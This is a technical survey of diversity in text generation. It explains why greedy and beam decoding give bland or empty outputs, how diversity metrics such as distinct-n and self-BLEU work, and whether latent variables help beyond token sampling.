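# Diverse outputs from encoder-decoder models: generic replies, latent variables and their failures

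## What is a one-to-many task, and what makes a sequence model deterministic?

In language processing, a one-to-many task has several good outputs for a single input. Conversation is the clearest example. A latecomer who asks "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" might hear "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" or "Why do you even care?", all of which are acceptable. Tevet and Berant (2020) collected these replies from crowdworkers for *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*.

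Translation is also one-to-many, though less obviously. *Mixture Models for Diverse Machine Translation* (Shen, Ott and colleagues, 2019) gives three human translations of one Chinese sentence about a vote. One translator wrote "It was rejected by 58% of its members who voted in the ballot", another "Of the members who voted, 58% opposed the contract transaction", and the third "Of the members who participated in the vote, 58% opposed the contract". Some of this freedom is a matter of taste, and some comes from differences between languages. For example, a translator working from a language without grammatical gender into one that has it must often choose a gender that the source leaves open.

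Many questions leave even more room for different answers. *Variational Memory Encoder-Decoder* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2018) uses an example from Reddit, "What is your favorite scene in film history?", which has about as many good answers as there are films. A question about the date of a battle has only one right answer, but there are several ways to word it.

### From an input to a probability for every output

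Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. The English-German system of Shen and colleagues had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. An encoder-decoder model, or sequence-to-sequence model, is a network with two parts. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (Shen, 2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which the encoder turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and the decoder writes the output from left to right. At each step, the decoder combines a weighted average of the encoder's vectors with a summary of the tokens written so far, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

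Each token depends on the input and on all earlier tokens, which is what "autoregressive" means. The probability of a whole output $Y = y_1, \dots, y_n$ for an input $X$ is therefore a product:

$$p_\theta(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. Most large language models today have no separate encoder, but they compute the same product, with the prompt in place of $X$.

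Suppose a toy model receives the input "What's for dinner?" The first token of its reply is "I" with probability 0.6 or "Pasta" with probability 0.4. After "I" comes "forgot" (0.5), "cooked" (0.3) or "ordered" (0.2), and the reply ends there. After "Pasta", the reply either ends (0.9) or continues with "again" (0.1).

| Reply | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| I forgot | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
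| I cooked | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 |
| I ordered | 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Pasta again | 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.04 |

The training data are pairs of an input and an output that somebody wrote. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximize the sum of $\log p_\theta(Y \mid X)$ over all the pairs. This objective does not require a single right answer. If the dinner question appears a hundred times in the data and the reply is "Pasta" 36 times, the best-fitting model gives "Pasta" a probability of 0.36.

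### From probabilities to a string

Decoding is the step that picks a string from the distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. In the dinner example, it starts with "I" and ends with "I forgot", which has a probability of 0.30. The most probable reply (the mode) is "Pasta", at 0.36. Beam search gets closer to the mode because it keeps several partial outputs at each step. With a beam of two, it keeps both "I" and "Pasta" after the first step and finds the more probable reply at the next. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) used a beam of 200 in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*.

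Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so "Pasta" comes out about 36 times in a hundred and "Pasta again" about four times. The decoder can adjust these probabilities by dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. The probability of the first token "I" goes from 0.6 to 0.69 at $T = 0.5$ and to 0.55 at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Two common variants remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and nucleus (or top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

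Tevet and Berant show how temperature affects a model finishing a story about a fire next door. At a temperature of 0.25, four of the five endings were "It was a fire." At 1.1, the endings varied more and included "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was."

### Two senses of "deterministic"

Researchers use "deterministic" for two different things, often without saying which. It can describe a network with no random variable inside it, which always gives the same probabilities for the same input. Shen uses the word this way. It can also describe a decoding rule that returns the same string each time, as greedy decoding and beam search do and sampling does not. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates the two. It first describes a language model as a fixed function from a text to a distribution over outputs, then discusses how to pick from that distribution. The clearest usage is "deterministic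 model" for the network and "deterministic decoding" for the rule.

The dinner model is deterministic because nothing inside it is random. It still defines a distribution over five replies, and repeated sampling will eventually produce all five.

Le and colleagues wrote in 2018 that early encoder-decoder models gave promising results, but that the deterministic nature of these models "proves to be inadequate in many realistic settings". They named translation, question answering and dialogue as tasks that would benefit from stochastic models, because each requires a variety of outputs. Their remedy was to put randomness inside the network through a latent variable, usually written $z$, which is a random quantity that influences the output but never appears in the data.

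As it stands, the argument has a gap. It goes from "the network contains no random variable" to "the system can't produce a variety of outputs", and that only follows if the decoding is deterministic as well. The four combinations look like this:

| | Most probable token at each step | Tokens drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| No random variable in the network | One string per input | Many strings |
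| Latent variable, drawn afresh each time | Possibly many strings | Many strings |

Le and colleagues' model belongs in the lower left cell, since it draws $z$ and then takes the most probable word. A fair test would compare it with both the upper left and upper right cells. The claim holds only if the distribution that a deterministic model learns is too narrow or too poor to be worth sampling from, or if a latent variable gives better variety than token-by-token sampling does. Both conditions have to be tested empirically.

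Li and colleagues mention sampling in a footnote but reject it, arguing that it is better to find a proper objective and optimise it exactly than to add noise to an inadequate one. They therefore blame the objective, whereas Le and colleagues blame the absence of randomness.

In theory, greedy decoding always returns the same string, but on real servers it often doesn't. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, in ordinary floating-point arithmetic $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to this effect. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, the model may then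 pick the other one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example using Qwen3-8B with one fixed prompt and greedy decoding. In a batch of 8, the output first differed from the stand-alone run at token 58, while batches of 32 and 128 made no difference.

Some current systems don't offer greedy decoding. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, reports that some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of 0. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature settings. Rounding only matters where two tokens are almost equally probable, so it is no substitute for real variety.

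### How researchers measure variety

The most direct measure is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the output that remains once the input is known:

$$H(Y \mid X) = -\sum_{x} p(x) \sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

For the dinner question alone, the inner sum is about 2.05 bits. Since $2^{2.05}$ is about 4.1, the five replies, which have unequal probabilities, are about as varied as four equally likely ones. Under greedy decoding, the entropy is 0.

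Most real datasets contain only one output for each input, which leaves $p(y \mid x)$ unknown. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, get around this by computing an entropy from the similarities among input-output pairs and subtracting the entropy of the inputs alone. Exponentiating the difference gives an effective number of distinguishable outputs. This number was 339 for the training text of OLMo, a language model with public training data, and 297 for plain samples from the model.

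The figure for greedy decoding was 219, even though its exact entropy is 0, because the measure pools similar inputs. Two slightly different openings with different continuations count as some variety, even if each opening only ever gets one continuation. The figure is useful for comparisons, but it is not the number of outputs per input.

Distinct-n is much cruder and much more common. Li and colleagues introduced it for dialogue. It is now the number of different n-token strings (n-grams) in a set of outputs, divided by the total number of n-grams. For example, three replies to the dinner question might be "I do not know", "I do not care" and "Ask me later". They contain 11 words, 8 of them different, so distinct-1 is 8/11, or 0.73. They contain 8 two-word strings, 6 of them different because "I do" and "do not" each occur twice, so distinct-2 is 6/8, or 0.75. Li and colleagues divided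 by the number of words in both cases, which would make distinct-2 here 6/11, or 0.55. Scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

Which replies are pooled matters more than the denominator. Li and colleagues pooled one reply to each of their test messages, so a high score means that different messages get different replies. This is a good check for stock phrases but does not show whether one message can get several replies. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) computes the score separately for each dialogue context, over several continuations of that context, which is relevant to one-to-many behaviour.

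Length is another problem, because long texts inevitably repeat common words. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) therefore also reports an adjusted version, which divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected if as many n-grams were drawn uniformly at random.

Wu and Farnia use the pooled version to show how much distinct-2 depends on decoding. They gave OLMo openings of three to five tokens and had it generate the next two to four. Changing only the decoding rule, from greedy to sampling, raised distinct-2 from 0.276 to 0.558, compared with 0.709 for the training text.

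Self-BLEU measures how similar a set of outputs are to one another. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many n-grams a candidate shares with one or more reference texts. In *Texygen*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) scored each output with all the other outputs as its references and averaged the results. A high self-BLEU thus means low variety. Identical outputs score 1 and outputs with nothing in common score 0. Some papers, such as *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), plot one minus the score so that higher means more varied.

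Shen and colleagues prefer pairwise BLEU, which compares the outputs two at a time, because it can distinguish sets of outputs that self-BLEU scores the same. For example, if a sentence has two valid translations, one system might return the first translation four times, while another returns each translation twice. Self-BLEU is at its maximum for both systems, because every output has an exact copy among its references. Pairwise BLEU is at its maximum only for the first system, because 8 of the 12 ordered comparisons for the second are between different translations. The names vary, however. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) computes the mean pairwise score and calls it self-BLEU.

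All of these n-gram measures compare wording. To compare meaning, researchers use an embedding model, which maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs. For example, "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful" share almost no words but give the same answer to the latecomer's question.

Tevet and Berant tested how well different measures capture diversity of content. Crowdworkers wrote five replies with different content to a comment, then rephrased one of their replies five times. A good measure of content diversity should score the first set higher. For replies to Reddit comments, the rank correlation between the score and the type of set was 0.34 for distinct-n, 0.59 for an embedding measure and 0.63 for human raters. Distinct-n tracked a model's temperature better than the human raters did (0.89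 against 0.81). Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text rather than its content.

### Why a variety score needs a quality score beside it

None of these measures reflects the quality of the outputs. In the dinner example, scrambling "I do not care" into "not care do I" removes both repeated word pairs and raises distinct-2 from 0.75 to its maximum of 1. Distinct-1 stays the same because it doesn't depend on word order.

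Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, ran the same experiment on a large scale. They had language models write four sentences around a few given words, such as "walk", "dog" and "park", then shuffled the words within each sentence. For GPT-4-turbo's sentences, shuffling raised distinct-4 from 93.04 to 99.94 out of 100, and raised inverted self-BLEU, on which higher means more varied, from 79.53 to 96.75. Sentences with their words in random order therefore scored as more varied than the originals on both measures.

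Shuffling barely changed the embedding measure (26.81 to 27.57), but the measure wrongly rose to 42.02 when the models wrote grammatical nonsense around the same words. Zhang and colleagues still recommend embedding measures, because on the low-quality sets these agreed far more often with a GPT-4o judge (80.7% of the time for the cosine measure, against 27.6% for self-BLEU). This is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because the judge was told that nonsense doesn't count as diversity, and the check against human judges covered only the high-quality sets.

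In machine translation, ordinary model output can also look varied partly because it is bad. Shen and colleagues took 500 English sentences, each with ten professional translations into German, and drew ten samples per sentence from a standard model. The samples had a pairwise BLEU of 24.1, against 35.5 for the human translations, so they looked more varied (lower pairwise BLEU means more variety). But the samples had a BLEU of only 37.8 against the human references, while the human translations scored 69.6 against each other, so much of the apparent variety was bad translation. Beam search produced good translations that were nearly all alike, with a BLEU of 69.9 and a pairwise BLEU of 73.0. Shen and colleagues look for models that come close to human translators on both scores, ideally matching their pairwise BLEU.

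## Why do deterministic encoder-decoders give generic outputs?

When Shen and colleagues translated with beam search, the outputs were good but nearly all alike. Beam search works worse in dialogue, where the replies are both alike and empty. Early neural chatbots answered a large share of messages with "I don't know" or something similar, although people rarely say this. Such a chatbot may still have learned the right probabilities.

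### The most common reply can still be rare

Suppose 100,000 people answer the question "What did you do this weekend?" Ninety percent of them give one of 900 specific replies, such as "We painted the kitchen", with 100 people giving each. Another 4% say "Not much", and the remaining 6% give rarer replies. A model that fits these data perfectly assigns "Not much" a probability of 0.04 and each of the 900 specific replies a probability of 0.001.

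The mode is therefore "Not much", even though 96% of the people said something else. A decoder that finds the mode always returns "Not much", while sampling would return it about one time in 25.

"Not much" is also a possible answer to "What's new?" and "What did the doctor say?", so it can be the most probable output for many different inputs. Specific replies are also at a disadvantage because their probability is divided among paraphrases. "We painted the kitchen" and "I spent it painting the kitchen" mean the same thing, but the model assigns each string its own probability. Stock phrases are short and have few versions.

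*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes choosing the mode as the right rule under 0-1 loss, where an output counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. For example, the best guess at a stranger's exact words is "Not much", which would be right 4% of the time, while no other guess would be right more than 0.1% of the time. But a good reply doesn't have to match what one particular person said.

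### Why images blur and text goes bland

In models that predict continuous quantities, having several possible answers causes a different problem. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, trained networks to predict the next frames of a video. The usual training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true pixel values. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A guess of 0 or 1 has an expected squared error of 0.5, but a guess of 0.5 has one of 0.25. The best prediction under this loss is therefore grey, a value that never occurs, and a whole frame of such pixels looks blurred.

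The video network outputs one number per pixel, so it cannot represent two possibilities, and nobody can list and score every possible frame. A language model does not have to average, because it outputs a probability for every token. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021) illustrates this with a sentence about one animal chasing another in the savanna, where the model can give both "lion" and "cheetah" a high score. If the two words are equally common there, maximum-likelihood training gives each a probability of one half, and no word "between" them gains probability. The trained model still has this variety, but it is lost when a decoder searches for the most probable output.

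Mathieu and colleagues added a second network to their video prediction model and trained it to distinguish real frames from predicted ones. They trained the prediction network to produce frames that the second network would classify as real. This loss favours sharp frames, because an average of two possible futures is easy to recognize as fake. The predictions became sharper, but the prediction network still gave only one prediction per input, and feeding it random noise made no observable difference.

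### Penalizing replies that fit every message

Li and colleagues documented the problem in dialogue. "I don't know" appeared in only 0.45% of the lines in their film subtitles, yet it was their trained model's top reply to "What are you doing?", "what is your name" and "How old are you?" Four stock strings, including "Oh my god" and two that begin with "I don't know", made up 32% of all generated replies.

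Better answers appeared further down the list of candidates. For the question about age, "I don't know" had an average log-probability of −0.79, against −1.64 for "Twenty-five". The model gave some probability to answers that stated an age, but no single age was probable enough to rank first.

Li and colleagues proposed ranking replies by maximum mutual information (MMI) instead. For a message $X$ and a reply $Y$, the quantity is

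$$\log \frac{p(X, Y)}{p(X)\,p(Y)} = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y)$$

Here $p(Y)$ is the probability of the reply when the message is unknown. A reply scores well if the message makes it much more probable than usual. In practice, Li and colleagues used a weight $\lambda$ to control the size of the penalty:

$$\hat{Y} = \arg\max_Y \{\log p(Y \mid X) - \lambda \log p(Y)\}$$

Suppose "Not much" makes up 2% of all replies to all messages, and "We painted the kitchen" makes up 0.002%. After the weekend question, the probability of "Not much" doubles to 4%, while that of the kitchen reply rises 50-fold to 0.1%. At $\lambda = 1$, the kitchen reply scores higher. At $\lambda = 0$, the rule is the ordinary search for the mode, which selects "Not much". The two replies tie at a $\lambda$ of about 0.53.

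Bayes' theorem turns the same rule into a second form:

$$\hat{Y} = \arg\max_Y \{(1-\lambda)\log p(Y \mid X) + \lambda \log p(X \mid Y)\}$$

The second term is the probability of the message given the reply. Someone who overhears the reply "We painted the kitchen" can make a fair guess at the question, but "Not much" gives hardly any clue.

Both forms had practical problems. The first penalizes all common word sequences, including grammatical ones, so it sometimes produced ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest. In the second form, $p(X \mid Y)$ can be computed only for a finished reply, so they generated a long list of candidates with beam search and reranked it. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) points out that this requires training another model in the reverse direction. Both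 forms also included a term for the length of the reply.

| Test data | Decoding | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Beam search | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Twitter | Greedy | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Twitter | MMI, first form | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| Twitter | MMI, second form | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Film dialogue | Beam search | 1.28 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 |
| Film dialogue | MMI, first form | 1.74 | 0.0184 | 0.066 |
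| Film dialogue | MMI, second form | 1.44 | 0.0103 | 0.0303 |

MMI raised distinct-2 by a factor of 2.5 on Twitter and nearly 5 on film dialogue. Greedy decoding also beat beam search on Twitter, which fits the mode-seeking explanation because greedy decoding is worse at finding the mode. The second form of MMI helped less on film dialogue, probably because the candidate lists were already bland. These scores are pooled, so the gain is in variety across messages, and each message still got only one reply.

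The evidence on quality is weaker. Crowdworkers preferred the second form of MMI to beam search by a small margin on 1,000 Twitter messages, but they were instructed to favour specific replies over generic ones. In a separate task without that instruction, they rated the MMI replies 3.84 out of 5 on average but did not rate the beam search replies for comparison. A specific reply can also be irrelevant. For "I'm losing my grip", MMI replaced a stock phrase with "I'm the only one in the world."

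### Making translation more like dialogue

The same kind of network usually produces translations of a sensible length, so something about dialogue must make a difference. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, suspected that the cause was the number of plausible outputs. They trained the same type of encoder-decoder separately on 221,000 examples of film dialogue and 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs. The dialogue model's replies were about 19% shorter than the human ones, while the translations were only about 1% shorter.

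This comparison alone proves little, because the two datasets differ in size and in many other ways. Wei and colleagues therefore kept the translation data and the network but shuffled some of the German sentences, so that they no longer matched the English sentences they were paired with. The last column in the table shows the entropy of the words in the outputs, which falls when a few common words dominate.

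| Training data | BLEU | Length (% of human text) | Word entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 1.84 | 81.3 | 7.92 |
| Translation, unshuffled | 27.2 | 98.9 | 9.98 |
| 25% shuffled | 24.4 | 97.9 | 9.81 |
| 50% shuffled | 21.1 | 96.6 | 9.66 |
| 75% shuffled | 17.2 | 92.6 | 9.39 |
| 100% shuffled | 0.024 | 74.0 | 4.46 |

The outputs became shorter and more repetitive at every step, as Wei and colleagues had predicted, but the effect was modest until the last step. The weekend example suggests why. When 75% of the pairs are wrong, the correct translations of a sentence still share about a quarter of the probability. The rest is spread so thinly over unrelated sentences that few of them can become the mode. When all the pairs are wrong, the English sentence carries no information about the German one, so the model can do no better than return something common.

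Real dialogue lies in between, since a message narrows down the reply without determining it. Shuffling also adds wrong outputs rather than the many good ones found in dialogue. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce dialogue exactly, and conclude only that poor alignment between inputs and outputs could be one cause of the blandness. Pairs taken from film subtitles do include some wrong ones, though. Li and colleagues had no speaker labels and treated each line as a reply to the one before, even when the scene might have changed.

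One of Wei and colleagues' measurements did not fit the pattern. They used linear regression to test how well the decoder's internal state tracks its position in the sentence. The fit ($R^2$) was 0.17 for dialogue and 0.87 for translation. Partial shuffling lowered the translation fit to between 0.62 and 0.72, but with complete shuffling it rose to 0.85, and they had no good explanation for the rise.

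### When the most probable output is a bad one

"Not much" is at least an acceptable reply, but in translation the mode is often an empty output, as Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) showed in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Beam search only approximates the mode, so they wrote an exact search. It starts with the beam search output as the best complete translation, then extends partial translations one token at a time. Each new token lowers the probability, so the search can safely drop any partial translation that is less probable than the best complete one found so far. When no partial translations remain, the best complete one is the mode.

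With a standard English-German model, exact search returned the empty string as the most probable translation for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences. Beam search with a beam of 10 missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and its output was much better as a result, with a BLEU of 30.3 against 2.1 for exact search.

Multiplying token probabilities favours short outputs. If a model gives each token of a good translation a probability of 0.7, a 20-token translation has a probability of about 0.0008. An empty output consists only of the end marker, so it is more probable than that translation if the model gives the marker a probability of 0.001. A good 40-token translation has a probability of only about 0.0000006. In Stahlberg and Byrne's test, the most probable output was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

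When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out very short translations, the exact search returned slightly longer ones that were still too short. But when they forced it to match the length of the beam search output, it scored the same as beam search. High probability is therefore a reasonable guide to quality among translations of the right length.

Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that a bad mode is poor evidence of a bad model. MAP decoding means searching for the mode. They trained models to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples for each sentence. The samples mostly resembled human translations in length, word frequency and word order. Beam search outputs resembled human translations less and were usually too short.

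The models also spread probability widely. On sentences similar to the training data, the 1,000 samples together covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, they covered less than 1%. When the samples included the empty string, it appeared only about once in 1,000. Eikema and Aziz call the mode "essentially arbitrary" because it holds so little probability.

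They suggest choosing the output that is most similar, on average, to the model's other outputs, a rule known as minimum Bayes risk decoding. For $S$ samples $Y^{(1)}, \dots, Y^{(S)}$ and a similarity score $u$, it picks the sample $h$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u(Y^{(s)}, h)$$

An empty string scores badly because it resembles none of the other samples. With 30 samples and METEOR, a translation metric, as the similarity score, this rule did better than beam search on the Nepali and Sinhala test sets (26.0 against 24.3) but worse on German (34.4 against 37.1). Beam search also reached 25.9 on Nepali and Sinhala when the models used label smoothing, a common adjustment to maximum-likelihood training. The rule still selects a single output, so it addresses bad modes but does not add variety.

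However, a mode is not bad just because its probability is low. If a trillion outputs are equally good, the most probable one has almost no probability but is still good. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) accepts Eikema and Aziz's view that researchers should judge the whole distribution, but looks for a cause of bad modes other than low probability.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) identifies small amounts of repetitive noise in the training data as a cause. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. Each good translation has probability $(1-\epsilon)/20$ and each bad output has probability $\epsilon/10$, so the mode is good if $\epsilon$ is below one third. A scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts. The mode is then bad once $\epsilon$ exceeds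 about $8 \times 10^{-30}$, even if the model is perfect. At that noise level, a random sample would almost never be one of the bad outputs.

They also found empty modes in LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model much larger than Stahlberg and Byrne's. Its mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. Most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer.

If ambiguity is responsible, the mode (the most probable output) should be a good output on tasks with few good outputs. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) tested this by training the same kind of Transformer for translation and grammar correction. Translation quality peaked at a beam size of 4 and then dropped sharply. Grammar correction stopped improving at a beam size of about 10 but did not get worse, and with larger beams the search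 always found the mode. The grammar model assigned the mode an average probability of 40%.

### How to divide the blame

Deterministic encoder-decoders give generic outputs mostly because of the decoding rule, which turns a reply that 4% of people give into one that the chatbot always gives. An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation, although they blamed the training objective. They trained their models by ordinary maximum likelihood and used maximum mutual information (MMI) only to choose among replies, so the gains came without any change to training.

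The data determine which output is the mode. When an input has many good outputs, each gets little probability, so a stock phrase or a small amount of noise can become the most probable output. Wei and colleagues' shuffling and the contrast with grammar correction both support this, and neither depends on changing the network.

Maximum-likelihood training is less to blame, at least in translation, where Eikema and Aziz's samples resembled the data, but it is hard to rule out completely. Yoshida and colleagues show that even a perfect model could have empty modes, but not that this fully explains the empty modes of real models. Stahlberg and Byrne attribute empty modes to a modelling error, and a larger Transformer that they had built for a translation competition had an empty mode for only 25.8% of the sentences. Better training or a larger network can evidently reduce the problem.

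Of the possible causes, the lack of a random variable in the network explains the least about generic outputs. The same deterministic design works well for grammar correction. Adding a latent variable $z$ would not change the most likely reply in the weekend example, because a model that fits the data perfectly must still give "Not much" a probability of 4% when averaged over $z$. A latent variable could help if the system draws $z$ at random before decoding, or if it improves the fit. Le and colleagues' claim that deterministic models are inadequate therefore needs evidence other than bland replies.

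*Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza, 2026) reports that beam search remains common in translation, including with large language models. The beams are usually small, often between 3 and 5. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) considers beam search less suitable for dialogue and stories, where the length of a good output varies more. Aboulalaâ reports that chat systems have stopped using it altogether and now sample their replies. If their replies are still too similar, beam search can't be the reason, and post-training is a more likely one.

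## If the model already defines a distribution, why is sampling from it not enough?

Drawing tokens at random already gives a deterministic model varied outputs, and in principle those draws can follow any distribution at all. This is the strongest objection to putting a latent variable inside the network. The chain rule of probability splits any distribution over outputs into next-token probabilities, with no approximation, and those are exactly what an autoregressive model computes. A large enough network can therefore match any distribution over sequences, including one that comes from a latent variable. Suppose a system first draws $z$ and then writes an output that depends on it. For someone who sees the output but not $z$, the probability of the next token is

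$$p(y_t \mid X, y_{<t}) = \sum_z p(z \mid X, y_{<t})\, p(y_t \mid X, z, y_{<t})$$

A network without $z$ can compute the same numbers, and then nobody could tell the two systems apart by their outputs.

In *The Free Transformer*, Fleuret (2025) proposes adding latent variables to large language models but accepts that they are not needed in principle. His example is a model that writes positive and negative film reviews. With enough data, an ordinary Transformer would write both kinds perfectly well, even though nothing in it picks "positive" or "negative" before the first word. So if a latent variable helps an autoregressive model, it must improve what real networks learn from limited data or how good their samples are in practice.

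### Guessing a hidden coin

Fleuret argues that a distribution can be harder to model without a latent variable. Let $Z$ be a fair coin that lands on 0 or 1, and let each symbol $X_1, X_2, \dots$ be a copy of $Z$ with an error rate of $e = 0.1$. Given $Z$, predicting the next symbol is trivial because the earlier symbols don't matter. If $Z = 1$, the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.9.

A model without $Z$ has to infer the coin from the symbols so far. After $k$ ones and $m$ zeros, Bayes' theorem gives

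$$P(Z = 1 \mid k, m) = \frac{(1-e)^k e^m}{(1-e)^k e^m + e^k (1-e)^m}$$

The next symbol is 1 if $Z = 1$ and the copy is right, or if $Z = 0$ and the copy is wrong. Adding the two cases gives

$$P(X_{k+m+1} = 1 \mid k, m) = \frac{(1-e)^{k+1} e^m + e^{k+1} (1-e)^m}{(1-e)^k e^m + e^k (1-e)^m}$$

After a single 1, this is $(0.81 + 0.01)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82$.

| Symbols so far | Probability that Z = 1 | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
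|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1, 1 | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Sampling with or without the coin gives the same distribution. For example, the probability of the sequence "1, 1" is ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41 with the coin and 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 without it.

The second formula is much longer than "0.9 if $Z = 1$", but it isn't hard to compute. The odds that $Z = 1$ are $9^{k-m}$, so the network only needs to count how many more ones than zeros have appeared so far. The coin example shows that removing a latent variable can complicate the rule, but it doesn't show that a Transformer would have trouble learning it.

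Fleuret's other example is somewhat harder. A line of 64 characters is blank except for a run of eight identical letters at a random position. Writing the line is easy if a latent variable gives the position. Otherwise, the model must keep updating the chance that the run starts at the current character. If the run hasn't started yet, that chance is 1/57 at the first of the 57 possible starting points, 1/56 at the second, and 1 at the last. A model that kept it at 1/57 throughout would leave out the run in 36% of lines.

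Fleuret expects errors in such running estimates to be unavoidable, and lists further drawbacks. The extra computation uses capacity, a few wrong tokens can make the rest of the text go wrong, and a concept that the model has to reconstruct from its own output may fail on unfamiliar inputs. These drawbacks are possible, but the examples don't measure how large they are in a real language model. The second also arises only if the model's probabilities are wrong. If they are exact, a 0 after a 1 is not a mistake, because such pairs occur in the data as often as the model produces them.

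### Does it matter where the randomness enters?

Someone who answers "What did you do this weekend?" probably picks something to talk about and then finds the words. A model that samples token by token has no first step of picking a topic. Its first draw might choose between "We" and "I", which determines almost nothing about the content.

In *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues*, Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2016) believed the root cause of empty replies was that randomness enters only when each token is drawn. A drawn token has to fit closely with the words just before it, but only loosely with words further back or still to come. They argued that training therefore favours local structure, such as grammar and common phrases, over global structure such as the topic. They pointed out that a recurrent network must use one state vector both to predict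 the next token and to keep the whole reply coherent. The training signal fades over long distances, so the network learns mainly to predict the next token. They expected the problem to be worst with highly varied data, and built a dialogue model with a latent variable to fix it.

Because of the chain rule, the first argument can only be about what a network tends to learn, not what it can represent. The second applies mainly to recurrent networks. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (Gu, Bradbury and colleagues, 2017) points out that information in a Transformer can travel any distance in a constant number of operations. Most current language models are Transformers, so the second argument is weaker than it was in 2016.

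Newer evidence suggests that the position of the randomness still matters. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) compares two ways of getting different solutions from small Transformers of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. One raises the temperature to 1.3 or 1.6, which adds randomness at every token, and the other perturbs the first token of the model's reasoning. Perturbing the first token consistently gave a higher pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, especially with 8 to 32 attempts. It also largely preserved accuracy on a single attempt.

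This supports Serban and colleagues' view that a random choice is most useful early, when it can affect everything that follows. The method has no latent variable, but a first token that leads to a different line of reasoning can serve the same purpose as $z$, and it is visible in the output.

### What sampling does to the text

A more practical problem is that sampling sometimes picks bad tokens. A language model gives a little probability to tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense in context, and these small amounts add up. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) call these tokens the unreliable tail in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. If the tail holds 1% of the probability at each step, 87% of 200-token texts will contain at least one token from it. One bad token can make the following ones worse. When GPT-2 sampled a continuation to a story about unicorns in the Andes,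 it soon produced "They don't tell what the lunch is".

Raising the temperature gives unlikely tokens more probability. Suppose ten good tokens share 99% of the probability equally, and 10,000 bad ones share the remaining 1%. At a temperature of 1.3, the bad tokens get about 13%. At 0.7, they get less than 0.01%. But in real text the good tokens aren't equally probable, and a low temperature also suppresses the less common good ones, because it lowers the probability of unlikely tokens whether they are wrong or just unusual.

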